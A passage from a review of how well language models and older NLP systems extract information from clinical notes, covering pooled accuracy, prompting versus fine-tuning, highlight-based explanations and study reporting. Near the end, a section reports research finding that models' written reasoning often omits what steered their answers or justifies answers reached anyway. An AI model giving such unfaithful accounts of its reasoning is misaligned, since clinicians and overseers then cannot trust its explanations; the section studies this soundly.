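| Correctly flagged | 9.1 | 182 |
| Missed | 0.9 | 18 |
| False alarms | 39.6 | 32 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 85% |

At 1% prevalence, four out of five flagged reports are false positives. The model could still help a researcher looking for rare cases, who would read about 49 reports instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten patients. It would be a bad way to fill a disease registry without human checks. Small changes in specificity also matter. Across its confidence interval, the share of flagged reports that are correct, estimated at 19%, could be anywhere from 12 to 23%.

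### What the pooled figures combine

The calculation assumes that the averages describe a typical system, but the studies differ too much for that. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 100% after rounding. Very large samples raise I², because even small differences then exceed what chance would produce, but the differences here were large. The counts that Yang and colleagues list for each study give sensitivities from 50 to 99% and specificities from 48 to 100%. A 2020 system by Lou and colleagues for spotting reports that call for follow-up imaging had the lowest sensitivity, finding 70 of 140 cases. A 2024 system by Le Guellec and colleagues, based on an open LLM, found 514 of 517.

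The studies also counted different units. One study, by Hassanpour and Langlotz, counted 69,400 items in only 150 reports, or about 463 per report, probably because it scored individual words. Most words are easy negatives, so its specificity was 97% even though 13% of the items its system marked were wrong. Specificity calculated over words is a poor guide to how often a whole report will trigger a false alarm.

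When a study compared several models, Yang and colleagues kept only the one its authors judged best. They did this to avoid choosing a model themselves, but it favours high scores. If a team tests three models on the same 100 reports, the top model's score partly reflects how well it happened to suit those reports. The pooled figures therefore reflect each team's best result, and a hospital that picks one of these methods can expect somewhat lower scores.

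The comparison between LLMs and older methods is even weaker, because Yang and colleagues grouped BERT and other transformers with GPT-4, and classed rules, conventional machine learning and recurrent networks as "traditional" methods.

| Group | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, including LLMs | 13 | 90% | 97% | 0.98 |
| "Traditional" methods | 15 | 88% | 96% | 0.96 |

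The difference in AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but a real advantage could easily go undetected in 28 very different studies. The comparison also doesn't show whether prompting works as well as training, because the first group includes both prompted models and fine-tuned BERT models. The two groups were also applied to different reports and questions. The only characteristic with a significant effect was the number of body parts involved. Systems that extracted information about a single part had an AUC of 0.99, against 0.95 for several parts.

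Only eight of the 28 studies had external validation. Their pooled AUC was 0.97, against 0.98 for the rest, but the two groups tested different systems on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance any one system loses when it moves to another hospital. The reference standards were also a problem, because 20 studies did not report how well their annotators agreed.

The comparison by language is unusable. The figures for the 21 English-only studies are identical to those for the 13 studies in the LLM group, including every confidence limit, almost certainly because of a copying error. The English group also includes a study by Cotik and colleagues that, according to its title, used reports in Spanish.

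### Nine studies of breast cancer pathology

Pathology reports record what a tumour looks like under the microscope, and cancer registries pay people to copy the details into databases. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of LLMs on breast cancer pathology reports. A search of seven sources up to December 2025 found nine studies, which covered about 14,161 reports and more than 30 models. The best model in each study was between 87.7% and 97.4% accurate. The reviewers judged the studies too different to pool their results.

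The top of that range, 97.4%, comes from PubMedBERT, a small BERT model that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned and that the review counts as an LLM. It worked on synoptic reports, which already have fixed fields. Two studies reported the bottom figure, 87.7%. In Choi and colleagues' study, it is GPT-3.5's average over items that ranged from 47.6 to 98.2%. In Hart and colleagues' study, it is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on real reports in which annotators had marked only facts that were present, so it measures recall and doesn't account for facts that the model invented.

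Hart and colleagues also tested the models on artificial cases, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.0%. The models were 11 to 32 percentage points less accurate on real reports than on the artificial cases.

Some studies compared models with people. Balasubramanian and colleagues reported 96.1% for GPT-4o and 95.4% for a human annotator. However, they had built the reference standard by comparing GPT-4o's answers with one person's and resolving the conflicts. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o matches a human, because any error that both made would have counted as correct.

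Prompted GPT-4 outperformed a model trained for the task in one study and did worse than one in another. Sushil and colleagues used GPT-4 without examples on 12 classification tasks and got a macro F1 of 0.86, against 0.74 for a recurrent network with attention that they had trained on the hospital's reports. GPT-3.5 scored 0.55. In a later study by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned got every field right in 91.5% of reports, compared with 84.0% for GPT-4 with a prompt and 75.5% for human readers.

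Only one of the nine studies tested its system on outside data, and that test had 53 reports.

### Hospital notes in Calgary and Stanford

Radiology and pathology reports are short and fairly regular. Two comparisons from the summer of 2026 used general clinical notes, which are longer and messier.

Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, tried to repeat a manual chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to hospital in Calgary between 2017 and 2022. They ran open models inside a secure computing environment to identify each patient's long-term conditions. The figures are averages over the conditions, and the F1 in the last column is approximate because it is calculated from those averages.

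| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The smallest model missed almost no conditions, so it would rank first in a study that reported only sensitivity, but six in ten of the conditions it reported were wrong. Even for the largest model, three in ten were wrong. Many conditions are uncommon among inpatients, so a modest rate of false alarms can lower precision this much, as in the 1,000-report calculation. Martin and colleagues conclude that LLMs are good enough to consider in place of some administrative data, which also contain errors. They also found that results varied considerably between conditions.

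The Stanford results look much better. Chen and colleagues asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions, ten times each, about the latest clinic note for each of 100 patients. Three lung specialists answered the same questions independently and then agreed on a reference answer for each.

| Respondent | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 97.5% | 0.962 |
| o1 | 97.3% | 0.958 |
| Three physicians, average | 96.2% | – |
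| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 0.930 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0% | 0.870 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 90.6% | 0.850 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.2% | 0.681 |

Seven of the models did not differ significantly from the physicians. The precision and recall figures imply that about a third of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 67% accurate. GPT-3.5 was only slightly more accurate than that. The physicians had also helped to set the reference answers, which, if anything, raised their scores.

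The task was easier than Calgary's because a specialist had tuned the rules for every question, all the notes came from one clinic, and each question had only two possible answers. When Chen and colleagues instead asked gpt-oss-120b to choose among seven categories of lung disease, its accuracy fell to 91.1%. They had not refined that prompt separately, which may explain part of the drop.

The hardest question was whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse. Models generally answered it correctly 80 to 90% of the time. Some notes recorded more coughing in the history but "clinically stable" in the plan, often because someone had copied text from an earlier visit. The physicians disagreed about these notes too. A better model might not help, because the note may not contain the answer.

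### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

Most of the newest direct comparisons favour fine-tuning, and the gap is widest when a task has many labels.

Han and colleagues tested LLMs on Japanese case reports in which annotators had marked 113 types of entity, such as findings, tests and drugs, with separate labels for whether a finding was present, absent or suspected. The test set had 433 sentences with about 30 distinct entities each. Under lenient matching, the best prompted model had an F1 of 0.337, while two BERT models trained on 1,672 sentences scored 0.836 and 0.841. When the researchers fine-tuned the LLMs on the same sentences, the eight with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.882 and 0.914. The large models could therefore do the task, but a list of label names was not enough for them to label text as the annotators wanted.

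In that experiment, the LLMs had to write out every entity they found, whereas BERT only had to label words in the input text. When Han and colleagues capped the answers at 900 tokens, some lists were cut off and the fine-tuned LLMs lost five to nine points. If they had used only this lower cap, they might have concluded that some of these LLMs were no better than BERT.

Other recent tests of entity recognition and classification had similar results. In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, a fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT had a higher overall F1 than any zero-shot prompt, although adding guidance and rules to the prompt raised F1 for rare disease names from 0.614 to 0.702. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports poor to moderate zero-shot results for 109 psychiatric concepts in Spanish records. In *Reliable Multilingual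 Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), three LLMs sorted orthopaedic notes into six categories, and their best F1 in English was 0.215, far below the trained models. Two of the three were 7-billion-parameter models, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

The comparison with the most recent commercial models is *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026). It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other LLMs on CLIP, the task of finding follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. Only 11% of the test sentences contain such instructions. The LLMs matched or beat fine-tuned BERT models at detecting whether a sentence calls for action, but the BERT models were clearly better at sorting the actions into seven categories, such as medication, imaging or appointments.

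Dalmia and colleagues attribute many of the LLMs' errors to the annotators' conventions. In one example, the line "Discharge Disposition Home With Service" is labeled "appointment-related follow-up". A model trained on hundreds of such summaries can learn this convention, while a model given only a definition of the category has little basis for predicting that label. This explanation is plausible and also fits the Japanese results, but it doesn't account for all the errors. CLIP's labels come without reasons, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which errors come from conventions and which from misreading the note. A hospital that needs its own categories needs software that follows its conventions, whether the software learns them from examples or from a longer prompt.

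Fine-tuned models also do better at predicting what will happen to a patient. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* compares models on five prediction tasks. Lang1-1B, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, had a mean AUC of 0.852. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and no task-specific training, had a mean AUC of 0.725, and GPT-4o had 0.595. The gap almost disappeared when predicting deaths (0.959 against 0.942). Solved examples in the prompt may narrow such gaps. In *CliniBench*, Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2026) found that generative models predicted outcomes notably better when the prompt included cases of similar patients.

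*BRIDGE* covers far more tasks than any of these studies, but its main results include no small models trained for each task. A rough comparison is still possible because some of its tasks use the same public collections as the fine-tuned models of earlier years. Its leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, lists 107 models. Google's open model gemma-4-31B-it has the highest zero-shot average.

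| Task | gemma-4-31B-it, zero-shot | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, accuracy | 0.884 | 0.902 (largest GatorTron) |
| i2b2 2010, concepts, F1 | 0.497 | 0.900 (largest GatorTron) |
| i2b2 2014, de-identification, F1 | 0.774 | 0.930 (BioBERT) |

The test sets and matching rules may differ for the last two tasks, but that would hardly explain gaps of 16 and 40 points. On MedNLI, the prompted model comes within two points of the best fine-tuned one and beats ClinicalBERT. Its three possible answers (follows, contradicts or neither) have ordinary meanings that need no local knowledge. In the concept task, the model must also reproduce the annotators' decisions about where each phrase starts and ends.

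Prompted models remained weakest at medical coding. The best zero-shot score on BRIDGE's coding tasks was 9.9 out of 100, and few-shot prompts raised scores only to around 15.

BRIDGE's overall score averages accuracy and F1 with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, so it is not the percentage of tasks that a model got right. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, and the best zero-shot result for summarisation was only 34.7. Even an expert would probably score well below 100. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* contrasts a score of 92 on medical exams with 44.8% on BRIDGE and attributes both to one model. According to the benchmark's own figures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exams and 44.2 on BRIDGE, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 44.8.

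### Reviews and the models in use

By late 2026 the leading models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. None of the studies described here tested them.

| Work | Published | Search, tests or last update | Newest generative models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | October 2025 | November 2024 | GPT-4, Llama 2 |
| Shankar and colleagues | May 2026 | December 2025 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
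| Chen and colleagues | June 2026 | February to March 2025; open models from August 2025 | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss-120b |
| *BRIDGE* leaderboard | Online | April 2026 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gemma 4 |

Delays add up because a team may publish months after running a model, and a reviewer may find the paper only in the following year. The meta-analysis appeared 11 months after its search and was two years behind by November 2026. Primary studies are slow too. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* reported BRIDGE's results as news in June 2026, although the commercial models in BRIDGE were at least a year old. Later reviews also repeat older results. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, for instance, repeats the 2023 finding that a fine-tuned BioClinRoBERTa beat GPT-3.

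This delay most affects claims about how good LLMs are in general. With the same prompts, accuracy on the Stanford notes ranged from 70% for GPT-3.5 to over 97% for o1 and gpt-oss-120b. Yang and colleagues' averages combine several generations of models, so the near-tie between their two groups doesn't show how a current LLM would compare with a recurrent network. Shankar and colleagues' advice on choosing a model, which favours GPT-4 variants and fine-tuned specialist models, was already out of date when it was published. They acknowledge that newer models may do better than those they reviewed.

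A newer model is not always better at a particular task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro did worse on the Stanford questions than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues suspect that the newer models were worse at following the strict requirement to answer in one word. The team had also tuned the prompts on GPT-4o, which may have favoured it. A hospital that switches models therefore has to test its prompts again.

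The advantage of fine-tuning has so far persisted across several generations of models. Studies found it with GPT-3 in 2023 and, for detailed categories, with GPT-5.2 in 2026. This is probably because general models are not trained on the conventions of a particular group of annotators, and greater ability alone would not supply them. A current model might learn these conventions from a full set of annotation guidelines in its prompt, but the studies here did not test that. Fine-tuning also benefits from better base models. In the Japanese experiment, fine-tuned LLMs overtook BERT.

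Prevalence affects the share of alarms that are right for every model, including the newest. If only 1% of reports have the finding, a system with 91% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.8% for 85% of its alarms to be right. The best current models may reach that specificity on some tasks. A hospital would need several thousand labelled reports without the finding to confirm it, because such a system would raise only one or two false alarms per thousand of those reports.

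## How often explanations are given and tested, 2021 to 2026

An explanation, such as a highlighted passage or a written chain of reasoning, might help hospital staff find out which of a system's answers are wrong, which an error rate can't show. One review of research from 2018 to 2022 found that few medical papers mentioned explanation. Another covered only papers that offered explanations and found that very few had tested them. Since 2023, researchers have had a public set of notes in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code. More recently, they have begun to test the reasons that large language models (LLMs) write.

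### Two reviews with different denominators

In *From admission to discharge* (2024), Klug, Beckh and colleagues collected 8,527 papers from language-processing conferences and workshops held between late 2018 and December 2022. They searched the titles for words such as "patient" and "clinical", which left 609 papers. After reading the abstracts, they kept 478 medical papers, 185 of which concerned clinical care.

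Only 21 papers explicitly mentioned explainability or interpretability. The reviewers' figure of 4% is a share of the roughly 480 medical papers, which include work on social media posts, where the output does not affect anyone's treatment. Even if all 21 were among the 185 clinical papers, they would make up only 11% of that group.

About 40% of the 21 papers highlighted the words that contributed most to a prediction, and another 40% used a model with interpretable parts. Six papers evaluated their explanations, three of them with one or two clinicians. Most of the others claimed that their model was easier to interpret but did not measure this.

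The title search probably missed some relevant work. For example, the paper that introduced PLM-ICD, the transformer that scored highest in the medical coding rerun, appeared at one of the workshops, but its title contains none of the search words. The reviewers also left out medical journals and general machine learning conferences.

*From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers from 2018 to 2022, found by searching four databases. All used deep learning on health care text and offered some form of explanation.

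| Feature | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Explained single decisions only | 37 |
| Used only private data | 32 |
| Shared code | 5 |
| Evaluated the explanations | 3 |

Of the three evaluations, one relied on the developers' own judgement, one on clinicians' judgement and one on a numerical index.

This review cannot show how common explanations are, because the reviewers excluded papers without them. Dividing the 42 included papers by the 4,147 records from the first search would not measure this either, because those records include duplicates and papers on other subjects. The 42 also leave out 25 papers that the reviewers dropped for not using deep learning, some of which may have explained simpler models.

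Huang and colleagues also report a trend towards interpretable models and away from post hoc explanations, a distinction they take from Rudin. They counted 29 uses of interpretable methods and 15 of post hoc ones. They classed attention, the most common method with 11 uses, as interpretable. That is doubtful, because an attention layer usually sits on top of a network whose hidden states nobody can read, and researchers disputed in 2019 whether attention weights explain anything. Counting attention as post hoc would give 18 interpretable uses and 26 post hoc ones, reversing the majority. Huang and colleagues mention the dispute and add that a heat map shows where a model "looks" but not how it interprets the words.

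### Whether clinical models need explanations

The usual argument for explanation has four steps. Clinical software makes mistakes that can harm patients. Clinicians must therefore be able to catch these mistakes in individual cases. To do that, they need to know why the software gave a particular answer. Explanation methods can show them why. If all four claims are true, hospitals should not use clinical software without explanations.

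Rudin accepts that people need a model's reasons but denies that post hoc methods supply them reliably, and would instead build models that people can follow directly. Such models have performed worse in medical coding, where CAML outperformed logistic regression, but they may still work for part of the task. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) compared the official titles of codes with the words that human coders had marked as evidence. For most codes the two had almost no words in common, but for some, such as snoring, they matched closely. Readable rules could probably handle such codes.

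According to Klug and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are inadequate for some clinical purposes and that researchers should concentrate on validation. On this view, clinicians do not always need to know the reasons for software's output, and could trust it if testing showed that it worked. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although its mechanism is only partly understood.

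Klug and colleagues agree that validation must be rigorous but argue that it does not meet the need for transparency. They add that guarantees are also hard to obtain in research on robustness. They want developers to state what an explanation is for and then test whether it serves that purpose.

The purpose of an explanation affects what it has to achieve. Suppose software suggests 1,000 codes and validation has shown that 90% of its suggestions are right. A human coder should expect about 100 errors but doesn't know which suggestions are wrong. If the software highlights "hypertension" in the note, the coder can read the sentence and confirm the code, even if something else drove the prediction. A plausible passage is enough for this purpose, provided the coder reads it critically.

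Explanations can also be used to find a shortcut, such as reliance on the hospital letterhead, but for that purpose they must be faithful. External validation could also expose this shortcut, because accuracy would fall at a hospital with a different letterhead. But few of the radiology studies in Davidson and colleagues' audit included external validation, which critics of explanation recommend.

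### Evidence marked by professional coders

Mullenbach and colleagues had to ask a physician to rate CAML's passages one by one, and any new method would have needed new ratings. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released a reusable set of annotated notes in *MDACE*. Professional coders read the records of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, assigned codes and marked the words that justified each one. The main team marked 3,934 passages, with an average length of 2.2 words or word pieces.

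That team marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify the code, as coders do at work. A second team, which coded 52 of the stays for doctors' fees, tried to mark all the evidence and produced 5,563 passages. The difference affects scoring because, if a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first, software that highlights the third loses points for a valid explanation.

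Before the main work, two coders in each team independently annotated the same three records. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 in the main team and 0.24 in the second. The coders often marked the same fact in different places. After they discussed their differences and a supervisor decided the unresolved cases, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Because the later figures were measured after this discussion, the earlier ones are a better guide to how closely two people agree when they work alone.

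The main team also confirmed only 45% of the codes that the Boston hospital had originally assigned to these stays. Missing surgical notes explain part of the gap, and coding rules had changed since, so the figure does not measure the hospital's errors. Because the codes differ, a network trained on the hospital's codes is tested on a somewhat different task in MDACE.

Cheng and colleagues then trained two versions of a convolutional network with attention. They trained the first only to predict the correct codes, and the second also to keep its attention weights close to the coders' marks. Measured word by word against the marked evidence, the first version had an F1 of 0.362 and the second 0.430. CAML averaged 0.214 over three training runs, but the runs differed so much that this average means little.

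The better network was much worse at matching longer passages exactly. In a sample of 50, it matched 30 of the 33 one-word passages but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For example, it would mark "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease", though either would lead a reader to the right place in the note.

### Attention multiplied by gradients

Marking evidence is expensive and would have to be repeated for each new coding system. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, looked for a method that could do as well without marked evidence. Several of them had also worked on the rerun of the coding models.

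They used a modified PLM-ICD and noticed that attention and gradients tended to go wrong in different places. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two. The score of token i for code j is

sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the token's input vector and fⱼ is the model's output for the code. The second factor multiplies each number in the vector by the output's sensitivity to it, then takes the length of the result. Here are invented values for the pneumonia code and the words "adm w/ PNA." from the progress note:

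| Token | Attention weight | Gradient score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| adm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| w/ | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| PNA | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Edin and colleagues found that attention often gave high weights to punctuation and similar tokens, which make up 32% of the test text but only 6% of the marked evidence. They suspect that the transformer stores information about the surrounding words at these positions, so the vector at a full stop may encode the diagnosis before it by the time the final attention layer runs. Training does not fix where this information is stored, which would explain why attention maps varied so much between training runs.

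The researchers trained each version of the model ten times and scored the explanations on 61 stays from MDACE. In the table, F1 measures the overlap with the coders' marks, and the last column is the share of cases where no token scored high enough to be highlighted.

| Training | Explanation method | F1 | Nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Gradients | 0.316 | 9.5% |
| Codes only | Attention | 0.366 | 21.1% |
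| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 0.422 | 13.5% |
| Codes only | AttInGrad | 0.415 | 3.0% |
| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 0.419 | 2.8% |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 0.430 | 1.2% |

Token masking teaches the model to predict codes from as few tokens as possible. The researchers present it as half of their solution, but with AttInGrad it added only 0.004 to F1, far less than the variation between training runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the way they computed the explanation. When they set the scores of punctuation tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose to 0.402 and AttInGrad's to 0.424, so filtering out punctuation explains only part of that gain.

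The method also relies on some human-marked evidence. Beckh and colleagues point out that Edin and colleagues used this evidence from 60 other stays to choose the score above which a token counts as highlighted.

Edin and colleagues used two deletion tests to measure faithfulness. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 and the explanation highlights "PNA". If deleting "PNA" lowers the probability to 0.30, the loss of 0.60 is the explanation's comprehensiveness, which should be high. If keeping only "PNA" gives 0.80, the loss of 0.10 is its sufficiency score, which should be low. AttInGrad with token masking did best on both tests among the three main approaches. Attention trained on evidence marked by people had a sufficiency score about twice as high, so this training did not produce the most faithful explanations.

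Repetition in clinical notes complicates the deletion tests. The invented note mentions "PNA" twice, on admission and in the pasted plan, so deleting one mention might barely change the prediction even if the model relied on both. Consistent with this, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, found that PLM-ICD lost less accuracy than an older recurrent network when they deleted the tokens with the most attention. They suggest that pre-training helps PLM-ICD recover the information from the remaining text.

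### Near misses and unscored errors

A coder who only needs to find the right part of a long document might find these highlights more useful than an F1 of 0.42 suggests. Beckh and colleagues counted different kinds of match for the models with the best explanations in Edin and colleagues' collection. The better one, which was trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer.

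Two of the researchers also read the cases where the highlights didn't overlap with the coder's evidence. They judged that about half of these highlights meant the same as the evidence but came from elsewhere in the note. Neither researcher was a medical expert, and they compared the phrases out of context, so the proportion is approximate.

Other highlights were harder to judge. For hypertension, a model might highlight "ACE", as in ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs used to treat it. The drug is a real clue, but doctors also prescribe it for other conditions, and a treatment does not justify the diagnosis that led to it. A faithful explanation may therefore show reasoning that a coder should reject.

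The largest gap in these scores is that they exclude wrong codes, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. The coders marked evidence only for codes they considered correct, so nobody could score the highlights for codes the software assigned by mistake. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could persuade a coder to accept a wrong code. To test this, researchers would have to give coders a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, with and without highlights, and compare their decisions. None of the studies covered here that introduced or used MDACE did so.

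### Passages quoted by language models

A prompted LLM can give evidence in a more natural form by quoting the note. Li and colleagues tested this on 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV in which medical professionals had marked evidence for 989 different codes. The annotations were more inclusive than those in MDACE, with about 36 passages marked per summary, including drugs and indirect mentions.

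The researchers gave an LLM a summary and one of its codes, and asked for the supporting passages. Gemini 2 Flash had a word-level F1 of 0.301 and Llama 3.3 had 0.278. The attention weights of PLM-ICD scored only 0.043, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers took the 200 tokens with the most attention, while the annotators marked about 13 tokens per code on average. Even if those 200 included every marked token, F1 could not rise much above 0.12. Gemini still did clearly better in a fairer test with 50 tokens and only the most common codes, scoring 0.294 against 0.081 for attention.

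Gemini also improved when the prompt included examples from five annotated summaries, with its F1 for the hypertension code rising from 0.270 to 0.538. As in the named entity tasks, part of the difficulty was learning what these particular annotators would mark.

These passages do not explain any decision by Gemini, because the hospital had already chosen the codes. They are more like those from the code-description method in the CAML experiment, which found convincing passages without using the network. Li and colleagues measured only how well the LLMs' passages matched human marks and did not test their faithfulness. The passages may still be enough for a coder who wants to check a bill, but they do not show an engineer why PLM-ICD suggested a code.

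The quotations also need checking, because the LLMs sometimes returned wording that did not exactly match the note. The researchers wrote software to align the quotations with the original text. Asking for evidence for all the codes at once gave incomplete results, so they used a separate prompt for each code, about 15 per summary.

To avoid this cost, they trained a smaller model to mark Gemini's passages and label them with codes. It matched the annotators' exact phrases better than Gemini did, with an F1 of 0.265 against 0.182. Its micro F1 for coding was almost equal to PLM-ICD's, but it did worse on less common codes, which lowered its macro F1 to 0.535, compared with 0.611 for PLM-ICD.

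### Written reasoning and accuracy

LLMs can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. This often helps with mathematics, and it gives a clinician reasoning to read. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on BRIDGE's 87 tasks, once asking for only the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. With reasoning, 82 models scored lower, and most of the 13 that improved gained less than a point.

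| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 | 36.2 |

Weaker models' scores generally fell more. The researchers also rewrote the prompts in four ways for four open models, and the scores still fell, so the original wording is unlikely to be the cause.

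For GPT-4o and three other models, researchers grouped the answers by reasoning length and compared both kinds of prompt on the same items. The loss was larger where the reasoning was longer and smaller where it mentioned more of the medical concepts in the note. Neither pattern proves a cause, since a model that handles a note poorly may both write more and stray further from the note.

A plausible explanation is that each additional step is another chance for error. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to check for faults in the reasoning on three MIMIC-based tasks, such as predicting death. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 25.4% of Llama 3.3's. A clinical expert checked a sample and agreed with at least 97% of the faults o3 reported, although this rate does not count faults o3 missed. The expert also saw models treat past conditions as current ones. In the invented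 progress note, a model that made this mistake would treat yesterday's plan as current and, reasoning correctly from it, conclude that the patient still takes ceftriaxone.

The study's finding applies to a standard instruction to think step by step, with models available by 2025, and does not show that reasoning is useless for clinical text. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen "thinking" models already reason before they answer, whatever the prompt, so for them the experiment tested a request for more reasoning. Formatting may account for some of the losses. In one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave a readable answer more than 90% of the time when asked to reason, which implies that some models did not reach that rate. On the Stanford lung notes, two models trained to reason, o1 and gpt-oss-120b, had the highest scores.

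### Whether the written reasons drive the answer

A model can write sound reasoning that played no part in its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes general research in which Turpin and colleagues used features of the prompt to steer models' answers, and the models' written explanations never mentioned those features.

The same review reports a clinical test by Afolabi and colleagues (2026), who removed steps from a model's reasoning and checked whether the prediction changed. Only about 10% of the steps affected the prediction on their own, and removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it worsened it. If the reasoning had helped the model reach the right answer, removing steps should mostly have made the predictions worse, so the result suggests that much of the text justified an answer the model would have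 given anyway.

Testing steps one at a time can underestimate their influence, just as deleting one of two mentions of pneumonia can. If two steps each support the same conclusion, removing only one may change nothing, even though removing both would change the conclusion. So the 10% does not measure how much of the reasoning matters as a whole.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) measured both on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. One possible reason is that easy questions contain several clues, so no single clue cited in the explanation decides the answer. The result may not apply to hospital notes, which are less tidy than exam questions.

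All of these tests change the text and observe the output. A more direct test would compare the written reasoning with the model's internal computations. Researchers have begun to do this for general-purpose tasks, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that had done so by October 2026.

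## What studies of large language models measure and disclose, 2024 to 2026

A minority of published tests of large language models (LLMs) in medicine have used clinical notes. Researchers more often gave the models exam questions or invented cases. Many papers also omit the prompt, the model version or other details that another team would need to repeat the test.

### Exam questions, invented cases and patient data

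In a 2025 JAMA review, Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies of LLMs in health care. Only one in 20 used real patient data, according to Inside Precision Medicine. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* reports that almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. Only one study (0.2%) covered billing codes, the subject of much research on MIMIC, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management* (2026).

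Inside Precision Medicine also lists what the studies measured:

| Aspect measured | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.4% |
| Fairness, bias or toxicity | 15.8% |
| Deployment considerations | 4.6% |
| Calibration and uncertainty | 1.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a study could measure several aspects. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are right. A hospital could use that confidence to decide which answers a person should check, but only about six of the 519 studies measured calibration.

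A larger, later review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), found more patient data. It used LLMs to help identify and sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Material | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

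The two teams selected and sorted their studies separately, so the difference between 5% and 23% doesn't measure a trend, though it may partly reflect newer research. Patient data can also mean images or laboratory values, so fewer than 23% of the studies may have used notes. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had a sample of fewer than 30. Even with 30 cases, a model that gets 27 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 74% and 97%. LLMs outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had.

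### Studies that used health records

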